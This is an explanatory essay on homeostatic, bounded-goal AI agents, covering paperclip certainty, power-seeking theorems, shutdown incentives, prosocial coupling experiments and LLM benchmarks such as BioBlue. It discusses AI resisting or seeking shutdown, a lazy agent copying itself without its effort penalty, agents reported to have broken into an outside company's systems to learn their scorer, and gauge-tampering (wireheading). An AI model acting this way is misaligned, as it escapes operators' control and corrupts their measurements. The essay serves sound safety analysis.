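*Superintelligence 12*, which summarises a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Because the AI can never be quite sure that it has succeeded, even this modest goal could lead it to turn most resources into infrastructure.

The capped agent in the earlier example made itself more certain by ordering spare clips. An agent with a set point can't do this for long, because its target is two-sided and every surplus clip counts against it. To become more certain, it has to measure more accurately, manufacture more reliably or guard what it has.

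Under a squared penalty, the gain from reducing an error shrinks quickly as the error gets smaller. Cutting the error in a count from 2 to 1 lowers the penalty by 3 points, and cutting it from 1 to 0.5 lowers it by 0.75. Each further halving gains a quarter as much as the one before. An agent with an error of 0.5 has only 0.25 points left to gain, however much equipment it builds.

The agent's response to that remaining fraction depends on how much effort it takes. Suppose a tank should hold 100 litres and a single gauge reading is typically wrong by 2 litres. If the agent averages n independent readings and adjusts the water to match, the average squared error is 4/n. If it minimizes this error plus a penalty of 1 point per reading, it takes 2 readings. At 0.01 points it takes 20, and at 0.0001 points it takes 200. With no penalty, it never has a reason to stop.

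A target range helps because the agent only needs to know that the level is inside it. If there is no penalty between 95 and 105 litres and errors are normally distributed, four readings around 100 litres leave less than a one-in-a-million chance that the level is outside the range. The agent may still doubt that the gauge works, and more readings from the same gauge won't resolve that doubt.

Once a deadline has passed, the agent has no incentive to keep checking, because checking improves its score only if it can act on what it finds. If the score depends on how many clips are in the box at five o'clock, nothing the agent learns at six can change it. A target of keeping 100 clips in stock indefinitely has no deadline, so another check could always be useful.

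Drastic steps to become certain that a target has been met can also put the target at risk. An agent might take over a data centre to recount its clips, and people might respond by switching it off and emptying the box. If the agent sees a one-in-a-billion chance that its count is wrong and a one-in-a-million chance that a takeover would end this way, it does better to leave the data centre alone. This protects people only while they can stop the agent, so the protection weakens as the agent becomes more capable.

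Pihlakas recognises a version of the problem in safety goals. He says an AI with an excessively strong safety constraint might devote the universe's resources to verifying that it is completely safe. He recommends diminishing returns for safety checks too but, as with the tank, diminishing returns won't stop an agent that loses nothing by checking.

According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into an outside company's systems, apparently to learn how the scorer worked. Those agents were not homeostatic, but an agent with a set point would also have a use for such information if it didn't know exactly how its designer measured the target.

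### A lazy agent with a tireless helper

An agent that stops checking because effort is penalized might look for a way around the penalty. A commenter on Pihlakas's post imagines an AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and is also "lazy", meaning it finds every thought and action slightly unpleasant. It won't build a fortress around the bin for a tiny improvement in the odds. But it could rent server time, copy its own code and trained model, and delete the part that makes it lazy. The copy would work tirelessly to raise the probability of success from 99.99 per cent to 99.9999 per cent and beyond. The commenter compares this to a person who can't concentrate at a desk job and takes a stimulant to get out of debt.

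Suppose the agent loses 1 point per unit of effort, and a fortress would take 1,000 units and improve its expected score by 5 points. The agent won't build the fortress itself. If launching a copy to build it takes 2 units and the copy's effort doesn't count, the agent gains 3 points by delegating. If the designer also counts the copy's effort, the agent loses 997 points by delegating.

The commenter adds that having other needs doesn't remove this incentive, because the agent can meet them while the copy builds the fortress. The copy keeps the original's target, so it still won't aim for a million clips, but it lacks the original's reason to stop once the result is nearly certain.

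Pihlakas agrees that this could happen, but says he meant homeostasis to be only one of several properties a safe agent needs. He also disputes that the helper has no downside for the agent, because the agent remains responsible for whatever the helper does and people will hold the agent to account. He adds that a properly built helper would have several objectives of its own, including the main agent's other needs, and would get diminishing returns from a higher wall. Finally, he points out that a request for 100 clips doesn't usually mean that 100 clips must stay in the bin, since someone may be expected to collect them.

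The point about responsibility works only if responsibility affects the agent's score. Operators would have to notice the helper, trace it back to the agent and impose a penalty that the agent expects. The properly built helper described is one that people would want, but the objection concerns a helper that the agent designs for its own purposes. The point about collection is stronger, since a fortress is useless once someone has taken the clips away. But it is useless because the task has ended, so a capped agent or a satisficer with the same one-off task would have no use for it either.

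A squared penalty does give the agent another reason for caution. If a faulty helper has a one-in-a-billion chance of filling the bin with a million clips, the expected loss is about 1,000 points, far more than the 5 points the fortress is worth. A capped agent would lose no points for the extra clips. The set point therefore discourages delegation to a helper that might overshoot, provided the agent recognises the danger.

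A related dispute is whether AI systems would want to improve themselves. The usual expectation is that they would, because greater capability helps with almost any goal and each improved version could improve itself again. Salib (2026) rejects this view in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. One reason for an agent to hesitate is that its successor might pursue a different goal. The commenter's example is a hard case for this argument, because the agent changes only one part of its code and leaves its goal unchanged.

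### What the power-seeking theorems cover

The arguments about certainty and helpers concern particular agents, but other researchers have studied what agents with many different goals would have in common. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. It measures power in a given state by averaging, over many possible reward functions, how well the best policy for each could do from that state.

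Suppose the reward for being in each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down for good stays in one state, so its power is 1/2, the average of one random number. An agent that can reach two states and remain in the better one has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers. Turner and colleagues prove that most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open in environments with certain symmetries, which often arise where an agent can be shut down or destroyed.

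Turner and Tadepalli use a simplified game of Pac-Man to illustrate what "most" means in these results. Either a ghost eats Pac-Man, or he survives and gets a cherry or an apple. They assign scores of 10, 5 and 0 to these three endings in all six possible arrangements. An optimiser picks the ending with the highest score, and a satisficer picks at random among endings that score at least 3.

| Score for being eaten | Number of arrangements | Optimiser survives | Satisficer survives |
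|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | always | always |
| 5 | 2 | always | half the time |
| 10 | 2 | never | half the time |

Across the six arrangements, each agent survives two-thirds of the time on average. An agent that chose an ending at random would survive just as often, because Pac-Man is alive in two-thirds of the endings. Turner and Tadepalli find the same tendency in agents that seek the lowest score. Their theorem therefore counts the goals for which survival is useful. It doesn't show that each agent has an additional desire to survive, or that a particular satisficer will seek power.

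The counting argument is hard to apply to set points because it swaps scores between outcomes. Under a squared penalty with a target of 100 clips, having 37 clips scores −3,969 and having 100 scores 0. If those two scores are swapped, the agent gets a perfect score at 37 clips, a terrible one at 100 and an almost perfect one at 99. No designer would choose this reward, yet it counts as one of the variants. Most variants of a set-point goal have no set point themselves, so a claim about most variants is mostly about other kinds of goals.

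Suppose a room settles at 18 degrees without heating or cooling, and the designer of its controller can choose any whole number from 16 to 25 as the set point. All ten targets are bounded, but for every target except 18, the controller has to keep running to hold the room there. If the controller judges the future by the room's temperature, its reason to stay on depends on whether the room would hold the target without it.

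Turner and Tadepalli also say their results do not prove that people will build AI systems that seek power against human interests. For example, the results don't apply to a decision procedure that ignores changes in its goal. Turner and Tadepalli also did not yet see how to extend the results to some more realistic environments, which have infinitely many states that the agent can only partly observe.

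Thorstad (2024) makes a broader criticism in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. He distinguishes three claims: that power would help an agent achieve its goals, that the agent will pursue power, and that it will pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. In his view, the theorems don't show that the first claim leads to the other two. They also assume very little about designers, whereas people want to know what will happen given the choices designers are likely to make.

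This criticism favours Pihlakas to some extent, since a designer who gives an agent several bounded goals is making such a choice. But Thorstad also reports a less reassuring result by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. Even with few assumptions about designers, Gallow finds tendencies to preserve options, to preserve current goals and to leave less of the future to chance. These tendencies explain the extra readings of the gauge and the resistance to a new target, neither of which requires the agent to seek unlimited resources.

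### How the score for ending affects shutdown

For an agent trained by reinforcement learning, the attitude to shutdown depends heavily on how the designer scores the end of a run. Suppose the agent loses points equal to its drive at every step, expects a drive of 2 at each one, and has a discount factor of 0.9. Its expected future cost is

2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + … = 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20

If shutdown scores 0 and no further penalties follow, the agent gains 20 points by ending the run, so it has a reason to press its own off switch or to behave badly enough that someone else presses it. If shutdown brings a penalty of more than 20 points, the agent has a reason to resist, and it is indifferent only if the penalty is exactly 20 points.

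Drive-reduction reward changes the result, because an agent whose drive stays at 2 receives a reward of zero. Shutdown scores 0, and the table shows the value of continuing for comparison.

| Expected drive | Penalty equal to the drive at every step | Drive-reduction reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stays at 2 | −20 | 0 |
| Falls from 2 to 0 at the next step | 0 | 2 |
| Rises from 0 to 2 at the next step | −20 | −2 |

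Under drive-reduction reward, a hungry agent that expects a meal gets more reward by continuing, while a fed agent that expects lasting hunger gets more by shutting down. If the agent's drive will stay the same, even a tiny penalty for shutdown makes it resist, whether the drive is 2 or 200. So although the two rewards have the same best policy in a run that never ends, they can favor different choices when the agent can end the run.

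No fixed shutdown penalty makes the agent indifferent to shutdown in all conditions. With a penalty at every step and a shutdown penalty of 20, an agent in good condition that expects a drive of 0.5 faces future penalties of only 5 points, so it would sacrifice up to 15 points to stay on. An agent in bad condition that expects a drive of 4 faces future penalties of 40 points, so it would sacrifice up to 20 points to be shut down. The right shutdown penalty also depends on how much weight the agent gives to the future, since a steady drive of 2 adds up to 200 points at a discount factor of 0.99.

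The designer could instead score shutdown at the reward the agent expected from continuing, which would be −20 in the first example and −40 for the agent with a drive of 4. The agent then neither gains nor loses by being shut down. It has no reason to protect the off switch from damage, or to avoid an accident that ends the run, unless the designer adds a separate reward for doing so.

These sums assume that the agent counts only the rewards it will receive. An agent that plans around the state of the world may also count what happens after it is shut down. Suppose its goal is to keep 100 paperclips in a box and the office uses 30 a day. One day after shutdown the box holds 70 clips, which scores −900, and after two days it holds 40, which scores −3,600. This agent has a reason to stay on even after meeting its target. It no longer has that reason if the office stops using clips or another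 machine takes over the job.

Interruptions are often temporary. If the agent's energy keeps falling during a pause while it cannot eat, the pause creates a shortage that the agent has a reason to avoid or prepare for, unless the operator keeps it supplied. Pihlakas worries about systems that become too important to switch off, and suggests that operators might slow them down gradually instead of stopping them.

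### Machines that have to look after themselves

Pihlakas uses homeostasis to argue that an agent will accept interruption, whereas the neuroscientists Man and Damasio (2019) use it in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* to argue for machines that protect themselves. Man and Damasio think that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have a "meta-goal of self-preservation", as living things do. They hope such a machine would develop something like feelings, which would give it motivation that its designers didn't have to supply.

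The machine's body has to be vulnerable for this to work. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains that a paper cut would do little harm to a metal robot. A robot made of soft materials with embedded sensors could detect a tear in its skin, recognise the threat to the parts underneath and start a repair. Man and Damasio expect a robot that is concerned with its own survival to find creative solutions that nobody programmed. Those solutions would be useful in a warehouse fire, but they would be a problem if the robot treated a technician working on it as the threat.

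Both proposals can be right about the machines they describe, because a designer decides which quantities a machine regulates. A robot that regulates only its battery charge is still at its set point if an operator switches it off with a full battery. If it regulates its ability to function, switching it off moves it far from its set point. Man and Damasio want the machine to value its own viability, so their proposal is more naturally read as describing a robot that regulates its ability to function. Pihlakas's list of targets need not include staying on.

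Man and Damasio suggest that a highly intelligent robot with feelings would not be a threat to people provided, for example, that it could also know the feelings of others. Science News reports that their two rules for robots are "feel good" and "feel empathy", and that the robot's feelings must be linked to those of others.

Man and Naoto Yoshida later tested a simple version of that link in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*. One simulated agent, the Possessor, had food and could either eat it or pass it to a Partner that had no other supply. Each agent's energy was either high or low, and the run ended if either agent's energy stayed low for ten steps in a row. When the Possessor regulated only its own energy, it rarely passed food. Letting it observe the Partner's energy made no difference. It learned to share only when Yoshida and Man added half of the Partner's drive to its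 own.

Knowing about another's need was therefore not enough, so the condition that a robot should "know about" the feelings of others, as Science News quotes it, is too weak. The obligatory link matters more. Agents with both the link and a view of the Partner's energy passed food more often when that energy was low, whereas agents with only the link passed it regardless of need.

The experiment also bears on self-preservation, although Yoshida and Man didn't design it to test this. The Possessor ended its own run early by not feeding the Partner. This is consistent with drive-reduction reward, because a Possessor that eats at every step keeps its drive constant and so earns nothing by continuing, while passing food puts its own energy at risk. Yoshida and Man describe no separate penalty for the end of a run. Under these conditions, a homeostatic agent maintained its body but had no incentive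 to prolong its run, which is closer to Pihlakas's expectation than to Man and Damasio's.

The link is harder to build when one party is a person. In a further test, the Possessor had to infer the Partner's energy from its outward expression. It learned to do this from how its own expressions matched its own energy, which worked because Yoshida and Man gave both agents the same mapping between energy and expression. A robot and its operator don't share such a mapping. If the robot's drive depends on how the operator appears, the robot could also gain by changing the operator's expression without meeting the operator's need, much as an agent can adjust its own gauge.

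Even an accurate link wouldn't guarantee that the robot accepts shutdown. Suppose an elderly man relies on a care robot and decides to switch it off. If the robot takes his future needs into account and expects him to go hungry without it, the link gives it a reason to refuse. To accept shutdown, it would also have to give weight to his decision, which a drive that measures only hunger leaves out.

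## What simulated animals and robots trained this way have done

Researchers have trained most homeostatic-reward agents in small simulated worlds. These experiments can show whether an agent's internal levels reach their set points and stay there, but most give a fed agent little chance to store or seize anything.

### From a satisfaction scale to a tiring body

George Konidaris and Andrew Barto built an early system of this kind in 2006. Laurencon and colleagues describe it as a simulated agent with several needs, each with a satisfaction level from 0 (completely unsatisfied) to 1 (completely satiated). The agent's reward was a weighted sum of these levels, although Keramati and Gutkin describe the reward as a difference in drive. With every move, the agent received a constant penalty for each need it wasn't meeting.

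The weights shifted over time toward resources that were hard to reach. Suppose an agent's satisfaction is 0.5 for both food, which is nearby, and battery charge, which takes a long trip. With equal weights, filling up on either adds 0.5 points, so the agent has no reason to make the trip first. If the weight on charge rises to 3, charging adds 1.5 points. The same weight would give the agent more reason to keep control of a scarce charger, if it could.

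This agent's satisfaction scale stopped at 1, so the agent could not have too much of anything. An experiment with such a scale can't show whether an agent would turn down food that takes it past a set point.

Laurencon and colleagues left out the weights because their agent could learn from experience how hard each resource was to get. Besides eating, it could walk, run, turn and sleep. As it moved, its muscles tired until it could no longer run, and then no longer walk. If it went too long without sleep, it could only sleep.

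Maps of how much future drive this agent expected from each place are the main evidence that it learned where to find what it lacked. They don't show how closely it kept its levels to their set points over time.

### One learner or one for each need

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, measured the internal levels directly. Their agent lived on a square grid with four resources, each concentrated in its own area. It started in the middle with all four internal levels at 0.5 and a set point of 5 for each. At every step it moved one square and absorbed whatever was there, while each level fell by 0.004. It could see only the nine squares around it and its own levels. The resources never ran out, but the agent had to learn within a single run of 30,000 steps, so its levels fell while it was still learning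 where to go.

The researchers compared two designs. The first had one neural network, which estimated how much future reward each move would bring. Its reward was the fall in a drive that combined all four needs. The second had four smaller networks, one for each need, and each network's reward was the fall in the drive for its own need. Both designs had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters in total, and every network received the same information.

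The second agent chose each move by adding up its four networks' estimates. For example, if the water network rates going east at 6 and north at 1, the food network rates them at 2 and 4, and the other two networks rate both at 0, the agent goes east, by 8 to 5. A large deficit usually produces large estimates and so determines the move, but several smaller needs can together outweigh it.

The single-network agent reached every set point the researchers tried. Its levels averaged slightly below the set points over the last 1,000 steps, which Dulberg and colleagues think may be because the levels started so far below them.

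The two designs differed more in how much random exploration they required. Exploration is harder than usual for an agent with several needs because it has to keep using the water it has found while it looks for food, as Yoshida and colleagues point out in their 2025 review. Both agents began by moving at random and ended with only 1 per cent random moves, and the researchers varied the length of this transition from 1 step to 10,000. The single network did better with a longer transition. Even with a one-step transition, the four networks did at least as well as the best single networks.

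Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each of the four networks learns from exploration driven by the others. When the agent goes to the water because it is thirsty, the food network learns about a part of the grid that it would not have led the agent to visit.

The four-network agent also settled at its set points sooner, while the single-network agent at first overshot them. From halfway through the run, the researchers held one level at 20, far above its set point. The four-network agent kept its other three levels steady, but the single-network agent's other levels moved away from their set points and did not clearly recover.

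The drive formula may explain part of this difference. The single network's drive was the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of the deviations. When the only deviation is a shortage of one unit of food, eating that unit earns 1 point. If another level is stuck at 20, the drive is about 225, and the same unit of food lowers it by only about 0.002. In the four-network agent, the food network still earns a full point. Holding one level at 20 therefore removed almost all of the single network's reward for correcting the others. One could test how much the separate networks themselves contribute by rewarding a single network for reducing the sum of the squared deviations, so that it also earns a full point.

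The team's later journal article, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), extended the comparison to various environments. Agents with a separate learner for each need coped well with changing environments and kept regulating their levels well as the researchers added needs. The researchers attribute this to built-in exploration and a more efficient representation of the problem. A single learner faces the rapidly growing number of combinations that Keramati and Gutkin warned about.

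Dulberg and colleagues' 2022 results are good evidence that both kinds of agent stop consuming. The researchers measured the average deviation from the set point over the second half of the run, penalizing levels above it as much as levels below. The agent absorbed resources by being near them, so it could stop only by moving away.

The experiment could not test acquisition, because the agent could store resources only in its body. Dulberg and colleagues also used a discount factor of 0.5, the value at which the single network performed best, so a reward ten steps away counted for only about 0.1 per cent as much as an immediate one. Even with external storage, such an agent would have almost no reason to prepare for a shortage.

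A longer horizon could also make the four networks' reward estimates less accurate. Each network estimates future reward as if it alone will determine every later move, but the other networks' outputs may lead to different moves. With a discount factor of 0.5 the error is small, because later moves carry little weight in the estimate.

### Bodies that have to learn to walk

An agent with a more realistic body has to learn to move before it can regulate anything. In simulations reviewed by Yoshida and colleagues, agents had to reach food to control their internal states, and they learned to coordinate their whole bodies as a side effect.

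In 2024, Yoshida, Tatsuya Daikoku, Yukie Nagai and Yasuo Kuniyoshi reported that agents achieve homeostasis when their reward is the difference in drive. According to *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, Yoshida and coauthors also found that, as the theory predicts, a simple reward for capturing food did not produce homeostatic behaviour. Yoshida, Hoshinori Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi applied the approach to robot behaviour in a 2024 preprint.

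The four-legged animal in Yoshida and colleagues' nutrition study had eight joints, and its neural network set the force on each of them 20 times a second. It sensed its posture, its two nutrient levels, and the direction and distance of nearby food. Ten red and ten blue balls of food lay in a walled arena. Each ball raised the matching nutrient by 0.1, and both nutrients fell steadily, so the animal needed one ball of each colour about every 33 seconds. It died if either level went more than 1 above or below its set point of 0, so it could die of overeating as well as hunger.

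The reward was 100 times the decrease in the sum of the squared deviations, so the animal lost 1 point if it ate a ball when it was at the set point. The reward was not purely homeostatic, because the animal also lost points for tilting its body and using force. These penalties made training easier. The network trained on up to 150 million decisions, or about 87 days of the animal's life.

Yoshida and colleagues recorded the animals' nutrient levels just before each of the first 100 balls they ate. The animals chose food according to which nutrient they lacked. They ate any ball they came close to, so they could avoid eating one only by steering around it.

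### Food with the wrong balance

The study's main purpose was to see what these animals would do when no available food could satisfy both needs. Nutritional biologists have studied this problem by offering real animals a single unbalanced food, which forces them to eat too much of one nutrient, too little of the other, or some of both. The biologists have described three typical compromises.

Suppose an animal needs 10 units each of a red and a blue nutrient, and its only food is 80 per cent red and 20 per cent blue. Under the "closest distance" rule, it stops when its two totals are as near as possible to the target. Under the "equal distance" rule, it stops when its excess of red equals its shortage of blue. Under the "no interaction" rule, it eats until it has enough blue, however much red comes with it.

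| Rule | Total eaten | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest distance | 14.7 | 11.8 | 2.9 |
| Equal distance | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| No interaction | 50 | 40 | 10 |

Biologists have observed all three patterns in locusts. Yoshida and colleagues reproduced them by changing the simulated body while keeping the reward function the same. Simulated animals with two independent nutrients roughly followed the closest distance rule. When the body could convert a surplus of one nutrient into the one it lacked, they followed the equal distance rule. When the body discarded any surplus of one nutrient, so that its level never changed, they followed the no interaction rule.

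The researchers also changed the compromise without changing the body, by making deviations in blue count 2, 4, 8 and then 16 times as much as deviations in red. Errors in red grew, and the animals moved from the closest distance rule towards no interaction. In the example above, a weighting of 16 to 1 would increase the best total from 14.7 units to about 31, including 25 units of red. An agent can therefore consume far more of one thing than it needs if its designer gives that need a low weight and the same food also meets a need with a higher weight.

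When the food was mostly red, the animals ate more red than the closest distance rule predicts. Yoshida and colleagues think the animals were misled by their training. Blue balls had contained only the blue nutrient in training, but in the test every ball contained the same mixture. Animals that were short of blue kept collecting blue balls even though they already had too much red. The researchers had switched off learning for the test, so the animals could not correct the mistake. Their set points and internal gauges were accurate, but they overate because they relied on an outdated cue.

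Some animals also died, and the results cover only the survivors. Each test lasted 8,000 steps, long enough for an animal that ate nothing to starve. On the most unbalanced food, an animal that began at its set points had to eat about 10 to 27 balls to keep both nutrients within the fatal limits. In the tests with weighted drives, the researchers left out any food on which fewer than 10 of 20 animals survived. The agreement with the locusts is therefore less impressive on the most unbalanced foods, where the results include only the more successful animals.

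### When one agent controls another's food

Yoshida and Man's sharing experiments come closer to testing acquisition, because one agent (the Possessor) controls all the food of another (the Partner). In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), they based the first experiment on studies in which capuchin monkeys passed food through a mesh to a neighbour that had none. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* repeated the experiments and added the tests in which the Possessor had to infer the Partner's energy from its expression.

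In the simplest version, the Possessor either eats or passes food at every step. An agent with high energy has a 10 per cent chance of dropping to low energy at each step unless it receives food, so a Possessor that has just eaten still has a reason to eat again. With a discount factor of 0.99, passing the food loses it only about 0.003 points of reward on average, because it can eat at the next step if its energy drops.

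Without a link between the two drives, the Possessor gains nothing from the Partner's recovery, so even the 0.003 points it risked by passing food can explain why it rarely did. A Partner that starts with high energy and receives nothing reaches the starvation limit after about 20 steps on average, in runs that could last 2,000. With the link, feeding a hungry Partner was worth about 1.5 points, 500 times that risk, and runs became long.

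The unlinked Possessor illustrates how a homeostatic agent with no present need can, purely as a precaution, use up a resource that another agent urgently needs. Two features of this world limit the comparison with other agents. Energy can't go above "high", so the Possessor isn't penalized for overeating. It also controls the food from the start, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would try to gain control.

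A second world removes the first limitation. The Possessor moves along a row of five positions, with food at the right end and the Partner at the left. It can pick up one piece of food and either eat it or carry it to the Partner. Energy now varies continuously around a set point of 0, and the run ends if either agent's energy goes more than 1 above or below that point. Each agent needs a piece of food about every 33 steps. The Possessor can deliver one piece, return and eat another in 12 steps, so it has plenty of time to feed both.

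The table shows how long the two agents lasted on average when the Possessor had to rely on the Partner's outward expression. A small neural network, the decoder, estimated the Partner's energy from that expression. Yoshida and Man compared a trained decoder with one that kept its random initial settings.

| What the Possessor had | Steps with trained decoder | Steps with untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
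| Sight of the Partner's expression | 356 | 368 |
| Estimate of the Partner's energy | 342 | 295 |
| Linked drives | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Linked drives and sight of the expression | 2,625 | 1,125 |
| Linked drives and estimate of the energy | 2,812 | 1,182 |

A Partner that starts at its set point and receives no food lasts 333 steps, so the Possessors without linked drives did little or nothing to keep it alive. Linked drives made runs several times longer even with an untrained decoder, which Yoshida and Man had not expected. They suggest continuous energy levels may be responsible, since they saw no such effect in the two-state world. Results with untrained decoders also varied widely, with margins of error around 800 steps.

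Possessors that had linked drives but could not see the Partner's energy again fed it whether or not it needed food. An unnecessary meal does no harm in the two-state world, but here it can push the Partner above its set point, so the Partner's drive varied a lot in this condition.

In the third world, both agents roam a field and can collect, eat and pass food. At each step, each agent has a 1 in 2,000 chance of an accident that leaves it unable to move. An immobilised agent dies after about 300 steps unless the other feeds it. Again, agents learned to help only when their drives were linked. In one recorded sequence, an agent fetched food for its immobilised partner, which could then move again.

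An agent in this field has a selfish reason to keep the other alive, because it may later need rescuing itself. Agents without linked drives did not learn to help, but this may reflect how little weight they gave the future. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Yoshida and Man used, the whole future risk of an accident counts for about as much as a 5 per cent chance of one now. With 0.999, it would count for about as much as a one-in-three chance. An agent that planned further ahead might therefore protect a potential rescuer without any concern for its welfare, and might gather spare food for the same reason. The agents here could not gather spare food because they could hold only one piece at a time.

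### An agent that can reach its own gauge

In all these experiments, an agent could raise its levels only by taking in the resource. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) gave an agent a second way to earn homeostatic reward, a "tamper" action that did not help with its task. One of the agent's needs was to explore, which it normally met by reaching a view of its surroundings it had not yet seen in that run.

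*Satisfied, Not Solving* proves that the total return from the homeostatic signal has an upper limit, but shows that a standard learning algorithm still learns to tamper. Researchers call this *wireheading*, after experiments in which rats worked for electrical stimulation of their own brains. The paper compares its tamper action with an earlier experiment by Burda and colleagues, who rewarded an agent for curiosity and let it change the channel on a television showing unpredictable images. The television drastically slowed the agent's learning.

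The comparison is useful because curiosity is an open-ended reward in that setting, where the television can always show something new. The result with bounded needs agrees with the earlier adjustable-gauge example, where a set point did not remove the incentive to tamper. The animals and grid agents that settled at their set points by eating had no option to tamper.

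## Language models given a target to hold

The simulated animals in the last section learned from many thousands of rewards for reducing a drive. Language models learn mostly by predicting text and from ratings of their answers, and have usually never earned such a reward. A model asked to keep a quantity near a target therefore has to work out from the instructions that more of it can be worse, and act on this at every step.

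Success shows that the model can follow a rule about "enough", which is different from finding excess unrewarding. Failure is weak evidence about agents trained on drive reduction. The tests are still useful because many AI agents now run on language models, and Pihlakas's safety argument for bounded goals depends on an agent being able to act on such a goal.

### Small worlds with food, coins and a neighbour

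The worlds where Pihlakas's agents eat, drink and collect coins are part of a set of nine benchmarks. In the November 2025 version, each benchmark uses a walled five-by-five grid. In the simplest, more food always scores higher. The other eight add complications, including dangerous tiles, wandering predators, upper and lower limits on food, and food that grows back. In the sharing benchmark, two agents depend on a single food tile that never runs out. Only one can eat at a time, and each agent scores points when the other eats.

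Pihlakas tested three standard reinforcement learning algorithms, each with three neural network designs. Every agent trained for about a million steps, and he repeated the training 100 times. He also tested GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, which read a text description of its surroundings and answered with a one-word action. It had one 400-step practice run in which it could see its rewards, then one 400-step test run without seeing them. For comparison, he added an agent that moved at random and one that followed handwritten rules.

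The table gives average scores for seven of the worlds when the layout changed between runs. The middle column shows the best result from any trained agent.

| World | Random moves | Best trained agent | GPT-4o-mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, more is always better | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Food with limits | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food that grows back | 9.04 | 4.67 | 1.05 | 0.64 |
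| Food and drink with limits | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| The same, plus gold | −177.25 | −174.82 | −169.05 | 16.73 |
| The same, plus gold and silver | −176.47 | −173.47 | −167.60 | 16.82 |
| Shared food | −87.45 | −81.79 | 11.35 | 41.50 |

GPT-4o-mini and the best trained agents performed almost perfectly when more food was always better. Once food had an upper and a lower limit, they did about as badly as an agent moving at random. The handwritten rules show that the task itself was not hard.

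GPT-4o-mini seems to have starved rather than overeaten. The lowest score any agent got was −92.75 in the world with food limits, and −185.50, exactly twice that, when drink had limits too. GPT-4o-mini got exactly these two scores, as did several trained agents when the layout stayed fixed. An agent that never ate or drank would get the same score every time, whereas one that overate would have reached its food sooner in some runs than in others, so its score would probably not match another agent's to two decimal places. This is an inference, because the table doesn't separate the penalties for too little and too much, but a low score in these worlds is not enough to show that an agent ate or drank too much.

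The trained agents' results are also hard to reconcile with those of Dulberg and colleagues' grid agents, which reached their set points within 30,000 steps. They rewarded reductions in drive, whereas Pihlakas's worlds penalise an agent for being outside its limits. The earlier finding that differences in drive are easier to learn from may explain part of the discrepancy, but the algorithms and worlds also differ.

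In the world with regrowing food, the random agent beat all the others because it took a while to find any food, and the food spread across the map in the meantime. The handwritten rules contain almost nothing about sustainability, so their score of 0.64 is weak evidence of what is achievable there.

In the sharing world, GPT-4o-mini did far better than any trained agent. This world has no penalty for eating too much, so the result is about taking turns, not satiation. With only one test run per world, any of GPT-4o-mini's scores could be a fluke. Pihlakas mentions experiments in which one of the trained algorithms did well in 95 per cent of trials and failed badly in the other 5 per cent. A single run would usually miss those failures.

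### BioBlue

A language model in a gridworld has to navigate as well as manage its needs. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) removes the navigation. At each step, the model reads its current levels and latest rewards, then replies with how much to consume. The paper tests GPT-4o mini again, along with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each model played each of four scenarios ten times, for 100 steps each time.

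In the first scenario, the model harvests potatoes that grow back faster when more of them remain. In the second, it holds one internal level near a target of 100 while random changes push the level up or down. In the third, it does the same for two independent levels, A and B. The model can consume more when a level is too low but can only wait when it is too high. Food is unlimited, so the two needs do not compete. In the fourth scenario, the model divides ten units per step between two open-ended goals with diminishing returns.

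Both models mostly succeeded with a single target. With two targets, both models repeatedly pushed one level far too high, often after handling the task well for a while. In the fourth scenario, both tended to pursue only one goal and abandon the other. Adding a sentence to the instructions about the benefit of balancing the two goals helped considerably but did not eliminate these failures.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose print extracts from individual runs. The table summarises five of them.

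| Scenario | Model | Trouble begins | What the model does | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two targets | GPT-4o mini | Step 8, then continuously from step 31 | Raises its portions of B by 5 at a time, up to 325 | B is 10,978 above target |
| Two targets | GPT-4o mini | Step 42 | Keeps eating B, up to 10 units at a time | B is 227 above target |
| Two targets | GPT-4o mini | Step 67 | Eats 5 units of B at nearly every step | B is 131 above target |
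| Two open-ended goals, no hint | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Around step 8 | Puts all ten units into A | A has 1,076, B has 154 |
| Two open-ended goals, with hint | GPT-4o mini | Step 2 | Puts all ten units into B | A has 125, B has 1,105 |

The paper gives no failure rates, so it is less clear how often this happened. It says only that the failures were systematic and that some runs went well to the end. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta about the same experiments, explains that averaging would hide the pattern because runs fail at different steps and on different objectives. That is a good reason not to average the runs, but the researchers could still have counted how many of the ten failed.

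The paper reports runaway consumption with two targets for both models, but the extracts also show it only for GPT-4o mini. In its extract, Claude 3.5 Haiku has a milder fault: it ate either nothing or 7 units, even when it was only 1 unit short, and so kept overshooting. But it stopped eating B when the level was 9 above the target and ate no more in the remaining published steps, while random changes carried the level up to 15 above.

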